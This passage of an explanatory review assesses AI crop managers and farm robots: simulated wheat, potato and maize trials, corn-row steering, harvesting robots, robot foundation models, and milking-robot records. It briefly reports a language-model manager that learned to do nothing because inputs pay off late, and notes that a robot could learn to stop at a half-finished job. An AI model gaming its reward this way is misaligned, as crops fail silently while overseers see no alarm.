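| New setting: nitrogen | 632 kg/ha | 98 kg/ha |
| New setting: irrigation | 113 cm | 28.5 cm |

Kaushik and colleagues do not explain why the learner collapsed, but its training suggests a cause. It trained for about a million simulated days, or roughly 4,100 seasons, and every season had the same weather on the same dates. A network can score well in such training by memorising what to do on each date, which stops working as soon as conditions change.

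The inputs fit this explanation. The learner could give one order a day, for at most 8 kilograms of a nutrient or 2 centimetres of water. Its totals therefore required orders on at least 192 of the season's 241 days in the familiar setting and at least 203 days in the new one, where the crop produced next to nothing. The wheat did not lack inputs overall, but the wrong nutrient at a critical stage or too much water could have ruined it.

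The result is strong evidence against training on a single season, but weak evidence that language models generally adapt better than reinforcement learners. The simulator can vary the weather, soil and growth parameters during training, but the reinforcement learner trained without any of this variation. The language model had presumably learned about wheat from texts covering many climates. Each setting was also tested for only one season, and Kaushik and colleagues report no repeat runs.

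The language model's harvest rose from 4,152 kilograms in the first setting to 6,519 in the second, but this may only mean that the second setting suits wheat better. No learner was trained in the second setting to show how much wheat could be grown there. In the first setting, where one was trained, the language model harvested 69% as much as the learner and used far less fertiliser and water. The learner's use of both was well outside normal practice. The guideline-based schedule that Gui and colleagues use for wheat applies at most 100 kilograms of nitrogen and 8 centimetres of irrigation.

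### Training in ordinary weather, testing in extremes

Gui and colleagues used much more varied training seasons. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 1,600 simulated potato seasons and, separately, 1,600 chickpea seasons. These seasons came from different places and years with ordinary weather. Every ten days, the model could irrigate, apply a nutrient or do nothing. The team then tested it on 128 unseen seasons from each of five weather groups. The table shows average scores in tonnes of crop per hectare, after subtracting the cost of inputs.

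| Weather | Potatoes, trained | Potatoes, untrained | Chickpeas, trained | Chickpeas, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6 | 6.2 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Dry | 6.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Wet | 9.6 | 7.9 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Hot | 10.8 | 9.0 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Cold | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Training helped in every group, including the four kinds of weather it had not focused on. The trained language model beat a conventional neural network given the same amount of practice by 1.16 to 3.54 tonnes per hectare. But averaged over the two crops, the conventional network did at least 0.7 tonnes per hectare better than an unmanaged field in every group, so it did not collapse as Kaushik's learner did. This supports the view that training on one repeated season caused much of that collapse, though Kaushik's test also changed the soil.

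These extremes are fairly mild. Gui and colleagues took 1,600 historical seasons per crop that they had not used in training. They set aside the coldest fifth, then equally large groups of the hottest, driest and wettest seasons from the rest. A "drought" in this test is therefore a dry season of the kind farmers see every few years, and the results provide little evidence about performance in a record drought.

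The scores also look better than they should because the simulated soil is poor. An unmanaged potato field yields only about 0.1 tonnes per hectare, so a manager gains a lot just by supplying the missing nutrients. The guideline-based schedule did worse than doing nothing in eight of the ten combinations of crop and weather, so it can't stand in for a competent farmer. The experiment shows which AI manager did best, but not whether any would match a person.

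Gui and colleagues trained one version of the language model to answer without first writing out its reasoning, and on potatoes it learned to do nothing. Inputs cost money and pay off only months later, so doing nothing was safe. On a real farm, this failure would be hard to notice from a distance, because the system would trigger no alarms and damage no equipment while the crop starved.

Other studies have given the manager information that no farmer has. In *Agri-SAGE* (2026), a language model wrote plans for growing maize and improved them with up to four rounds of feedback from a simulator, using ten years of weather. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) points out that this feedback used the whole season's weather, which nobody knows at sowing. Forecasts are useful for about two weeks, while a crop takes 90 to 150 days to grow.

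Charan and colleagues' own system makes a new plan every week from the weather so far, a seven-day forecast and, for the remaining months, the record of the most similar past season. It did better than the standard local advice across 11 years of simulated maize in South Asia. The simulated forecast is the true weather with errors added, so it is probably easier to plan with than a real forecast, which can miss a storm altogether. Charan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that AI managers trained in normal conditions needed retraining for extreme weather. The AgriManager results do not contradict that finding, because the extremes in those tests are mild.

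### Missing readings and a different simulator

Gui and colleagues also withheld some readings from a manager they had trained on maize. They scored it on a scale where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means following the guideline-based schedule. With all 15 readings, three separately trained copies averaged 5.4. Without the four readings for soil moisture and available nutrients, the average fell to 0.94. The copies scored 2.46, 0.67 and −0.30, so one did worse than doing nothing. The untrained model scored 1.39 without the same readings, so training had on average made performance worse when they were missing.

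Other changes did little harm. The average stayed at 4.4 or higher when the team renamed the readings or hid the weather, the crop's growth stage or the record of past inputs. A farm could use a result like this to decide which sensors need a backup. *CROPS* tries a software remedy, masking some readings during training so that the manager learns to work without them.

The missing readings are the closest any of these experiments comes to a sensor fault, but they are easier to handle than most real faults. They disappear from the list, so the model has a chance to account for their absence. A soil probe stuck at a normal value would instead keep reporting a plausible number.

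Moving a manager to another simulator changes more at once, because WOFOST, DSSAT and Cycles all simulate maize but use different equations, readings and units. In four of six transfers, a language model trained in one simulator scored lower in another than the untrained model did. Both exceptions were transfers into DSSAT, where the untrained model got the answer format wrong every time and the software treated each answer as an instruction to do nothing. Some of the apparent improvement in DSSAT therefore came from learning the answer format.

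Training on all three simulators worked better, but not on every task. Gui and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of tasks, leaving out some combinations of simulator, controls and goal. When the model was tested on one of the omitted tasks, making a profit from maize in DSSAT, it achieved 86% of the gain of a model trained specifically for that task. On the corresponding tasks in WOFOST and Cycles, it scored slightly below the untrained model.

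These transfers are a useful way to study the move from simulation to a real farm. If training on one maize model can make an AI manager perform worse on another, a high simulated score is weak evidence that it would manage real maize well. Gui and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop in performance came from the crop equations, because the controls, readings and weather also changed.

### A year in a simulated greenhouse

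*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests AI managers on decisions that are much harder to reverse than those of a field manager, who can correct a small mistake the following week. Each AI manager runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year, on 48 sites, without being told the crop variety, building or prices. A crop occupies a compartment for 180 days under fixed settings for temperature, carbon dioxide, lighting and ventilation, and the manager can only let it finish or destroy it. At the end of the year, the manager recommends one set of settings, which Ding and Feng score using three years of weather that the manager has not seen.

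A standard grower's setting earned 29.34 euros per square metre without any experiments. Three low-cost language models earned about the same, 28.02 to 29.62 euros. A numerical optimiser, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next experiment, earned 33.62 euros, 3.99 to 5.60 more than the language models.

The optimiser had a head start because it began from the standard grower's setting and Ding and Feng had tuned its statistical model on 788 earlier simulated crops. The language models began from their own guesses, which were worth 25.36 to 28.35 euros. The optimiser also improved more during the year, by 4.28 euros compared with 1.27 to 2.65 for the language models, but the tuned model probably contributed to that improvement. A fairer test would give a language model the same starting point and the same tuned statistical model.

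It would also use a stronger language model. Ding and Feng tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, which cost about 5 to 8 US cents per site to run. A commercial greenhouse could afford a far more capable model, so these results do not show the limit of what AI managers can do.

The size of the gap also depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng increased the heat passing through the side walls at 16 of the sites, the optimiser's lead shrank to 2.19 euros over DeepSeek and 0.90 over GLM, and MiMo beat it by 0.30. The simulated greenhouse had also failed a check of its temperature and humidity against outside data, so the exact margins would probably not carry over to a real one.

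The manager could read the sensors while crops were growing in half of the trials, and saw only the totals of finished crops in the other half. The readings did not improve any method's result. In at least 94% of the trials with readings, the language models waited for the first crops to finish before planting more, so the readings could not influence the next planting. A language model stopped a growing crop early in only one trial. The optimiser did use mid-season readings to choose plantings, but they did not improve its results either.

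The main reason to watch a real greenhouse overnight is that a heater or pump may stop. In this test, the simulated equipment kept working, and a manager could not adjust a crop's settings after planting. The results therefore do not show that an unattended greenhouse can do without monitoring.

### How much expert knowledge helps

The optimiser's head start suggests that local knowledge matters a great deal, and a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 supports this. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics* compares nine AI systems on tasks ranging from single operations to a complete season at a soybean research farm. The full-season systems' yields were 34% below a human benchmark without background from human experts, and 7% below with it. Advice from a language model acting as the expert also raised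 yields, but by less.

It is unclear how much of this work took place in a field. The abstract calls it a "preliminary field study" but describes an environment built from process models, sensors, machinery workflows and the farm's historical records. It does not state that the AI systems grew any soybeans, so the percentages should not count as results from real harvests.

The difference between 34% and 7% is encouraging for unattended work when someone can describe the problem in advance. For example, an agronomist can write down that the lower corner floods after heavy rain, and the AI manager can use the note while the agronomist sleeps. Notes help much less with novel failures. The study also found that the systems made more mistakes over longer periods, which matters for a manager that has to run a whole season.

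### Broken pumps, false readings and late contractors

Researchers have tested AI managers on changed weather far more than on failures of equipment or people. *AgGym* (2024) goes beyond weather by simulating how pests and diseases spread through a field, with and without spraying. But the experiments by Kaushik, Gui, Ding and their colleagues don't include broken pumps or late contractors. Every order reaches the field, and sensor readings may be noisy or missing but never get stuck at a false value.

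Ding and Feng accidentally created one data fault. Their software passed the greenhouse settings to a prediction program in a different order from the one used in its training, so the program read one setting as another. It gave no error message and kept producing predictions. In a later check, the same mix-up roughly doubled the prediction error halfway through a crop, from 5.8 to 12.6 euros per square metre. The optimiser, which had the same fault, averaged 31.10 euros before the repair and 33.62 after it, although the researchers also reselected one of its search settings. Its advantage over the standard grower's setting was less than half as large before the repair as after it. The researchers found the cause only after finishing the first part of the study.

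Engineers could inject faults like this, as Bohne and Kisliuk did with their simulated canola robot. A small program between the manager and the crop simulator could discard irrigation orders for a week, freeze the moisture reading or delay a spraying job by three days. Researchers would then measure how long the manager took to detect the fault, whether it called a person and how much yield it lost. They would also need seasons without faults to count false alarms. The test would make sense only if the manager checked the field often enough. Gui's managers decide every ten days, so a pump could be broken for more than a week before they could respond.

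Kaushik's system already has a reviewing model that might detect a failed order. After one potassium application, this model registered a rise in available potassium from 0.138 to 1.284, and the system moved on to another nutrient. The same comparison could show that soil moisture had not risen after irrigation. But all the models in the system depend on the same readings, so a false reading could cause a common-cause failure, affecting all of them at once, and several rounds of checking may not catch it. The model that adjusts the amounts can reduce an order but cannot cancel it.

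Even a manager that detected the problem might not be able to choose the right response. Suppose it has ordered water three times and the moisture reading has not changed. If the pump is broken, the crop is drying out and needs water from another source. If the sensor is stuck, the field may already be soaked, and more water would do harm. A flow meter on the pipe could show within minutes which one has failed, but the wheat manager's 15 readings do not include water flow.

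## Field and laboratory trials of robots

Field trials expose robots to problems nobody planned, such as ruts, fallen stalks and loose connectors, whereas a simulator includes only the failures that programmers have coded. Researchers can also test different designs on a disruption chosen in advance, such as a gap in a crop row, to see which one copes. But most trials last minutes or hours, and the people who built the robot are usually nearby.

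### Steering under a corn canopy

By midsummer, corn leaves close over the space between the rows. A small robot can drive underneath to measure plants or remove weeds, but satellite positioning is unreliable there, so the robot has to steer by camera or lidar. Tommaselli and colleagues compared two existing steering methods, CropFollow++ and CROW, with their own, LeCropFollow, on a TerraSentia robot in rows 0.75 metres apart. LeCropFollow's planner had been trained only in a simulator, among coloured cylinders.

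A network in CropFollow++ turns each camera image into three maps of 56 by 80 cells. One map shows how likely each cell is to contain the point where the rows seem to meet in the distance. The other two do the same for a point on the left row and one on the right. CropFollow++ keeps only the most probable cell in each map and steers by those three points.

This works well while the rows are clear, when the best cell in the left-hand map might have a probability of 90%. If a leaf hangs in front of the camera, the probability might spread over a hundred cells, leaving the best one with 2%. CropFollow++ still reduces the map to a single point and steers by it in the same way. In the next image, a twentieth of a second later, the best cell may be in a different part of the map, making the robot swerve for no good reason.

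LeCropFollow uses the same vision network but passes the whole maps, including the blur, to its world model. The planner uses that model to compare 256 short sequences of commands and combines the best 48 into its next move.

In training, each step earned a reward of

e^T / (1 + e^(S + C))

T is zero at the target speed and negative at any other. S rises with sharp turns and abrupt changes of command. C is 30 in a collision and otherwise zero. Driving straight at the target speed therefore earns 0.5 per step. Turning at the maximum rate, 0.9 radians per second, lowers that to about 0.27, and a collision lowers it to almost zero. A sharp turn therefore increases the total reward only if it prevents a larger loss. This probably explains why the robot made small corrections in gaps and held its heading until the row resumed.

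The planner cannot stop the robot, because the lowest speed it can command is 0.1 metres per second. This made little difference in the trials because a person dealt with every collision. A robot working alone would need a separate runtime monitor to stop it.

CROW steers by lidar. It looks for the neighbouring rows within a window 3 metres square and can manage with only one of them.

### One gap and 61 collisions

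The robot made 12 runs of 74.6 metres with each method while the corn was flowering. After a collision, someone put the robot back in the middle of the row and it continued. In a separate test, the robot made 15 runs with each method through a row that had an 8.7-metre gap on the left side.

| | CropFollow++ | CROW | LeCropFollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 74.6-metre run | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
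| Longest stretch without a collision | 38.9 m | 37.9 m | 38.9 m |
| Gap runs without a collision | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The gap test is strong evidence that LeCropFollow's design caused the 14-to-1 difference in results, which is too large to be luck. All three methods faced the same gap, and the two camera methods shared a vision network. Tommaselli and colleagues had also tuned the two older methods to the field, while LeCropFollow went there straight from the simulator.

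They then removed parts of LeCropFollow to find out which ones mattered. Without the planner, it did worse than any other version they tested, even though it still received the full maps. With a planner that looked only one step ahead, it did about as badly as CropFollow++. Receiving the full maps was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from planning more than one step ahead.

The result covers only one gap, where plants were missing on one side. Even for that gap, 14 successes in 15 runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 68% to almost 100%. A longer gap, or one on both sides, could easily violate the planner's assumption that the row will soon resume.

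LeCropFollow did no better than CropFollow++ over the ordinary runs, as their difference of 0.2 collisions was well within the variation between runs. LeCropFollow collided 61 times in 895 metres, about once every 15 metres, and every run had at least three collisions. At the target speed of 0.9 metres per second, it needed an intervention about every 16 seconds on average. A hectare of corn planted at this spacing has about 13 kilometres of lanes between the rows, so a robot driving all of them would need about 900 interventions at this rate.

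These rows were harder to navigate than the flat, uniform ones in which researchers often test such robots, and both older methods did worse than in their original trials. LeCropFollow averaged 4.8 collisions in 12 more runs after the harvest, among cut stalks and bare soil. This change in the crop's appearance made no measurable difference to its performance, though it might have caused a simpler camera system to fail.

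The team used the robot's logs to work out why it had collided. For example, they attributed a collision to rough ground or a fallen stalk if the robot had tilted by more than 25 degrees. Across all the trials, misread or blocked images caused 29 collisions for LeCropFollow and 70 for the older approach. LeCropFollow had 61 collisions in the flowering runs alone, so at least 32 of those must have had physical causes. These causes included rough ground, trouble carrying out steering commands and a bad starting position.

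Tommaselli and colleagues write that uneven ground often threw the robot off its heading and into the corn. Better images would not prevent this, because the planner receives the camera image and its own last command but no measurement of how far the robot turned. They suggest adding a controller that compares the commanded turn with the actual turn and corrects the difference. The trials had largely solved the disruption the researchers set out to study, but uneven ground, an older and more mechanical problem, still kept the robot from crossing the field alone.

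### Soil samples and a year in the forest

Difficult ground also caused the one manual takeover in a soil-sampling trial on an Australian cattle farm. *Towards Autonomous In-situ Soil Sampling and Mapping in Large-Scale Agricultural Environments* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2025) describes a solar-electric robot sent to drill at 30 sites across five hectares of pasture. The team had picked the sites on Google Maps to avoid trees, buildings and steep slopes. But the ground between sites 24 and 25 was steep and thick with grass, and a person had to drive the robot through it.

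The robot needed only one takeover in 30 trips, but all 30 samples needed an intervention. After each site, the robot returned to its base, where a person moved the soil to a mobile laboratory. It set off again only after the laboratory had received the sample, so without that person it would have collected one sample and waited.

The laboratory needed people too. Processing a sample took about nine minutes, and plant residue and small stones could clog the sample containers. Someone also had to condition, calibrate and dry the sensors. Skipping these steps often made the readings too noisy to use and could damage the sensors. A neglected sensor may still produce a number, so an unattended laboratory could send a farmer a bad fertiliser map without raising an alarm.

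Nguyen and colleagues also list hazards that the robot's navigation does not yet handle well. Its obstacle detector can miss logs and wire fences against the grass. Sprinklers and water pipes may lie anywhere in the field, and cattle move around, so a map cannot show where they will be.

A trial of a few days reveals little about wear, but *ALFRED* (Johnson, Quail and colleagues, 2026) followed one robot for a year. The robot, also called ALFRED, is a wheeled platform with an arm that carries lidar and cameras. Between June 2025 and May 2026, it surveyed a forest next to a university campus in Edinburgh, which the team used because it had no farmland. It made 528 passes along forest corridors on 29 days and never missed a scheduled survey.

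An operator walked behind ALFRED and steered it, while the motors held a constant speed and the arm swept through fixed positions automatically. The surveys therefore didn't depend on mapping software that might fail as the forest changed with the seasons. The team also kept ALFRED out of rain and strong wind, because its chassis is not waterproof. The year of surveys shows what breaks and who has to fix it, but it provides no evidence about unattended driving.

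In August, the cameras overheated in their printed housings, so the team redesigned the housings with ventilation holes. Around December, one of the two batteries deteriorated until a charge lasted about half an hour. Surveys that had taken one day took three until the team bought a new battery and a generator. Another time, the mount that held the arm's sensors was damaged, and the team replaced it the next day. On a later version of the robot, a loose connector kept cutting power to the network equipment, so the team replaced it with a screw-on connector.

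ALFRED could not repair any of these faults itself. It kept to its schedule because people could reach it and monthly surveys leave time for repairs. If a milking robot lost two days to a bad battery, the farmer would have to milk the cows some other way. The surveys produced only about 32 hours of recordings, roughly the length of three nights' tillage.

The team made repair easier by building the frame from standard aluminium struts, which they could cut with a hacksaw. An earlier prototype had a printed plastic cage, and several of its parts broke during assembly. Johnson and colleagues point out that parts made of the same weak material are likely to fail together, a small example of common-cause failure.

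They also found that a repair can leave a robot running with the wrong software settings. They often switched the robot between two builds, each of which needs its own software description of the robot's shape, weight and sensors. If someone loads the wrong description, the robot still runs but behaves incorrectly, which can be dangerous. A driverless tractor could have the same problem after a change of implement. In experiments with a more ambitious planner, small errors in timing or geometry could also make the robot map its own body as an obstacle. The planner would then report a collision with something that wasn't there, and a remote supervisor who saw a clear path might struggle to work out why the robot wouldn't move.

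### Picking fruit and vegetables

Harvesting robots have to touch the crop, and contact is what simulators reproduce least accurately. *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) reports that its robot harvested 92.3% of the peppers in simulation, but only 30 of 47 (64%) on an indoor testbed with real peppers on artificial plants.

In 13 of the 17 failures, the cutter missed the stem by a small vertical distance. If correcting that offset made all 13 attempts succeed, the success rate would rise to 91%, almost the simulated figure. Most of the gap between simulation and reality therefore came from one measurable error. A robot that simply tried again would probably miss by the same distance, though an engineer might fix the error in an afternoon.

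*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports a greenhouse trial in which a lettuce harvester used a controller trained in simulation to guide its arm. The skill learned in simulation carried over well, and the arm reached 136 of 144 plants (94%). The robot lost more plants in the later stages. It cut 124, kept hold of 111 and delivered 108 to the basket, so it completed the whole job for only 75% of the plants.

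It matters to a grower at which stage a harvest fails, and the overall rate doesn't show this. The robot never cut through 20 of the lettuces, so a person or a second pass might still have harvested them. It cut the other 16, but they then slipped or fell. At that rate, an unattended robot would drop about 110 of every 1,000 plants.

Outdoor trials have produced higher success rates than the pepper robot's, but people did part of the work. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes a robot tested in two commercial orchards in Washington State in October 2025, where 80.0% of its 1,738 arm cycles succeeded. A tractor pulled the robot from stop to stop, and an operator adjusted its position at each tree before the arms started. A blueberry picker described in *CLASP* (2026) succeeded in 23 of 25 field attempts, after people had moved it into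 place by remote control.

| Crop | Where | Success | What counted as one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peppers | Simulation | 92.3% | One harvest |
| Peppers | Indoor testbed | 30 of 47 (64%) | One harvest |
| Lettuce | Greenhouse | 108 of 144 (75%) | One plant, from reach to basket |
| Apples | Two orchards | 80.0% of 1,738 | One arm cycle, including retries |
| Blueberries | Field | 23 of 25 (92%) | One harvesting attempt |

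This table is not a reliable way to rank the robots. The blueberry picker made only 25 attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. The apple figure counts each retry as a new attempt, so the share of apples eventually picked was probably higher. If a second try had the same 80% chance as the first, two tries would pick 96% of the apples. That estimate is optimistic because a branch that blocks the first try can also block the second.

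The review *Robotics in Precision Agriculture* (2026) found that robotics researchers use "autonomy" to describe robots that need very different amounts of human help. It therefore classifies robots by which functions a person has to start, supervise or take over, and under what conditions. By that measure, the apple harvester picks by itself but needs people's help to reach the next tree. The review also recommends testing robots at sites and in seasons not included in their training data.

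What a robot does after a failed pick also affects whether it can work unattended. A harvester that misses one apple in five and moves on could work all night, leaving the missed apples for people to collect, while one that stops for help after every failed pick needs a person nearby even if it rarely misses.

The strawberry robot HarvestFlex was closer to the second kind. It picks a berry in six steps, from inflating its gripper and approaching the fruit to setting the berry down. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) explains that a failure or wrong output from any component interrupted the whole harvest. If each step worked 99% of the time, such a robot would stop about once every 17 berries. The robot also misjudged whether picks had succeeded, which made the interruptions longer. Its developers are therefore using cameras to detect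 faults early and start a recovery, which could increase the amount picked in a night more than another percentage point of picking accuracy would.

Seeding poses a similar problem with less visible consequences. On a testbed, the farm robot in *Agibot* (2026) correctly dispensed 52 of 55 seeds. Two landed in the wrong place, and a mechanical fault kept the third from coming out properly, leaving its spot empty. One missing seed hardly matters, but a planter that kept failing this way overnight would create the sort of gap that later sent CropFollow++ into the corn.

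### Robot models for many jobs

Each of these machines does a narrow range of work. A vision-language-action model is meant to control many robots in many jobs. It takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the tools in the crate", and produces motor commands. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training data has grown from tens of thousands of demonstrations by people controlling a robot to tens of thousands of hours of data from many kinds of robot. Developers also use videos of people, simulations and recordings of the robot's own attempts.

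These models can be too slow to control every small movement directly. Some run only a few times a second, so they usually produce a chunk of several future movements, which the robot carries out while the model prepares the next chunk. This makes motion smooth but can delay the response to a disruption. If someone bumps the arm halfway through a chunk, the model cannot correct the movement until its next output reaches the motors. A faster controller on the robot may keep the arm steady in the meantime, but it can't detect that the crate has moved and change the plan.

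The humanoid robot company Figure ran one of the larger tests of such a model in unfamiliar places. It tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of the trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version that had not first been trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

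*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes strict rules for Figure's robot trials in 30 homes. To get credit for tidying a room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure collected no training data in the homes, and its training data for these tasks did not include the toys, towels and bedding used there. The robot had practised the three jobs elsewhere, so the test measured whether it could do familiar work in new surroundings.

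A capable robot would score lower under a pass mark this strict than in most harvesting trials. If a robot had a 96% chance of picking up each toy, independent of the others, it would clear all 15 toys from only about 54% of rooms. But the strict mark is the right one for unattended work, because somebody still has to come if the robot misses even one toy.

The comparison is also relevant to the dispute between Figure and Rodney Brooks over what robots can learn from recordings of people. Both versions of the model had the same architecture and the same training for the three tasks, so the human recordings almost certainly caused the improvement. This is good evidence for Figure's approach and shows that human data can help a robot in places it has never been. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's point about touch, since handling toys, pillows and towels takes little force. Figure itself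 has added touch sensors to the robot's hands. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's account of the previous model, credits those sensors, along with cameras in the palms, with making new tasks possible, such as picking out single pills.

The robot was in working order in these unfamiliar homes, but it still had to recover from some of its own mistakes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a video in which the robot misses its grasp on the last object in a room, changes its angle and tries again without asking for help. Changing the angle is more flexible than repeating the same movement, which would not have helped the pepper robot. One retry in a company video shows that the model can recover from a missed grasp, but not how often it does.

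A failed camera is a harder test. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) examines how robots controlled by vision-language-action models fail physically when their cameras malfunction. A frozen image may be more dangerous than a black one because, like the reading from the soil probe stuck at a normal value, it still looks normal. A simple monitor can detect a black image, but with a frozen one the robot may keep reaching for an object it has already knocked over. If the camera is mounted on the arm, comparing its image with the arm's joint sensors could reveal the fault, since the view should change as the arm moves.

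### Learning from failures

Developers can turn a robot's failures into training data in two main ways. A person can take control when the robot starts to go wrong, and the model then trains on the correction, much as in DAgger. The model can also improve through reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts. This requires less demonstration, but something has to judge correctly whether each attempt succeeded, because a robot rewarded for half clearing a jam would learn to stop there.

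Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how companies use robots' failures to guide further training. Physical Intelligence develops general robot models and lets other companies train its latest ones for their own machines. These companies' robots had trouble with an inside-out garment, an ingredient that fell off a scoop and a factory part that landed in the wrong position. The companies responded in a similar way each time. They collected demonstrations, trained the model, tested it on the robot and used the new failures to decide what to record next.

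This cycle can be quick. The robot company Almond spent four days on it to produce a model that its two-armed robot uses to smooth the rough edges of small metal parts. On a farm, four days would be a reasonable time to make a new failure familiar to the machine, if a technician could safely reproduce it, but this would not help the machine the first time the failure occurred.

One of the examples is close to farm machinery. The company Actor has a wheel loader in Utah that scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck on a commercial job, with no operator in the cab. The loader shows that general models are being used for more than laundry, but it doesn't show that the work is unattended, since someone may still be watching from the edge of the site or over a video link. Physical Intelligence also names an agricultural robotics company and a dairy partner among its collaborators.

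Most of the robots in the announcement received their commands from a model on a remote server, and some had trouble with the network. Deere's tractors avoid this weakness by processing their camera images on board. A robot that depends on a remote server needs a local program to take over when the connection drops. That program may only need to stop a wheel loader, but it would need to do more for a robot holding a gate open for cattle.

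### How long robots run without help

A robot can complete most of its tasks and still be unable to work for long without a person. In many laboratory tests, staff put the objects back after every trial, so a dropped part never blocks the next job. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses a test that lets such problems accumulate. A robot repeats the same job, typically for an hour, and people reset the scene only when they have to. If the robot takes too long over a cycle or an operator has to stop it, the researchers record an intervention and restart it. They can then measure how much work the robot completes and how long it runs between interventions.

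An hour is short for this purpose. By the rule of three, an hour without an intervention would show with 95% confidence only that the mean time between interventions is at least 20 minutes. At that rate, a robot would need help about 30 times in a ten-hour night.

In June 2026, *Amerykanie pokazali coś, co mnie niepokoi* (Kowal, 2026) reported on a much longer test, in which one of Figure's robots worked for 24 hours without a break. This endurance is a real advance, because the test ran the motors, power supply and software together for a full day. Its value as evidence still depends on how often people helped and how much of the work the robot did correctly. Even a perfect 24 hours would show only that the mean time between interventions is at least about 8 hours, at the same 95% confidence. A robot with an 8-hour average would have a 29% chance of getting through a ten-hour night without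 an intervention.

Longer runs also reveal faults that develop slowly. ALFRED's cameras overheated only during extended operation, and its battery deteriorated about six months into the survey. A robot with a worn battery could pass an hour-long test every day and still run out of power during a longer run in the field.

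## Records from machines in commercial use

Some farms have relied on robots around the clock for decades. A Dutch dairy farm installed the first commercial milking robot in 1992, and *Unlocking insights*, a review of research on these machines, estimates that about 50,000 now work worldwide. Driverless tractors and carrying robots have much shorter records, which come mostly from their makers and individual customers.

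### Failed milkings and fetched cows

A milking robot is a stall with a mechanical arm. Cows walk in for the feed, and the arm cleans their teats, attaches four cups and removes them when the milk stops flowing. If the arm can't attach the cups, the gate opens and the next cow comes in. The first cow can come back later, so a failed milking rarely needs a person straight away.

Peiter, Irwin and colleagues, in *Daily data characteristics of automatic milking system in free-flow farms*, analysed a year of data from 36 farms in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The median was 5.4 failed milkings per robot per day, slightly above the makers' suggested limit of five. Each robot milked about 58 cows 2.8 times a day, so roughly 3% of attempts failed. The robots' software logged nearly every day on every farm, which makes this a more complete record than any maker has published for a driverless tractor.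 The data don't show how long robots were out of action, or whether a kicking cow or a worn part caused a failure.

Robots also recover from many smaller failures by trying again. In *Some Indicators of Milking Robot Efficiency*, Gaworski and Maciejak (2026) counted 26,073 attempts to attach a cup during 4,526 visits to one Polish robot in November 2024. That is 5.76 attempts per visit, where a perfect robot would need four. The arm made about 266 extra attempts a day. More of these were at the rear teats, which are harder to reach.

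A milking robot's reliability depends partly on the herd. Gaworski and Maciejak recommend selecting cows whose udders suit the machine, and Peiter and colleagues mention milking speed as a possible reason to cull a cow. A farmer who chooses cows in these ways removes some of the robot's most difficult cases, so its failure rate falls without any change to the robot.

People also have to fetch cows that don't come to the milking robots on their own. According to UW–Madison Extension's *Encouraging voluntary visits in automatic milking systems*, one study found that farms fetch about 4% of the herd per robot each day, or roughly three cows, while other surveys found up to 25%. The cows that need fetching can vary. On one Tennessee farm, 80% of the herd appeared on the fetch list at least once in seven months. Fetching is an intervention, but a farmer can usually do it at a convenient time of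 day.

### Infections that the robot misses

A person who milks by hand can notice mastitis, an udder infection, by seeing clots in the milk or feeling a swollen udder. On a farm with milking robots, sensors have to detect it and put the cow on a warning list. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* reports a study in which technicians in Bavaria examined cows on 114 farms and compared their diagnoses with the robots' alerts.

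The table shows the best result for two brands. The last two columns are calculated from the published detection rates.

| Brand | Infected cows | Share detected | Healthy cows flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLaval | 70 of 1,831 | 61% | about 190 | about 1 in 5 |
| GEA | 54 of 1,616 | 76% | about 325 | about 1 in 9 |

The DeLaval robots missed more than a third of the infected cows, even at the alarm threshold that gave the best results on this data. A lower threshold would find more infections but send the farmer to check even more cows that are healthy. The two brands' figures come from different herds, so they don't show which robot is better.

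An alert also helps only if someone reads it. In *Survey on dairy farmers‘ management practices* (2023), 68% of 47 Bavarian farmers said they checked the warning lists twice a day, while 27% checked once a day or less. The farmers spent a median of five minutes a day on the lists. If a cow appears on the list just after the evening check, nobody will look at her for hours, or on some farms for a whole day. The robot keeps milking in the meantime, so a count of stops would miss this kind of failure.

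### Night alarms

The most detailed evidence on night calls comes from a survey of Finnish farms that had milking robots in 2014 (Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup, 2016, *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*). The survey received 228 usable responses. Most farms had one robot and about 60 cows.

About 87% of the farmers had no night alarms or only a few per month, 12% had them at least weekly, and 1% had them almost every day. If a night lasts eight hours, less than one alarm a week means more than 56 hours of night work between alarms.

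Yet these alarms were the most common source of stress in the survey. The table gives the share of farmers who said each issue caused them some or a lot of mental stress.

| Issue | Some stress | A lot of stress |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at night | 51.3% | 20.2% |
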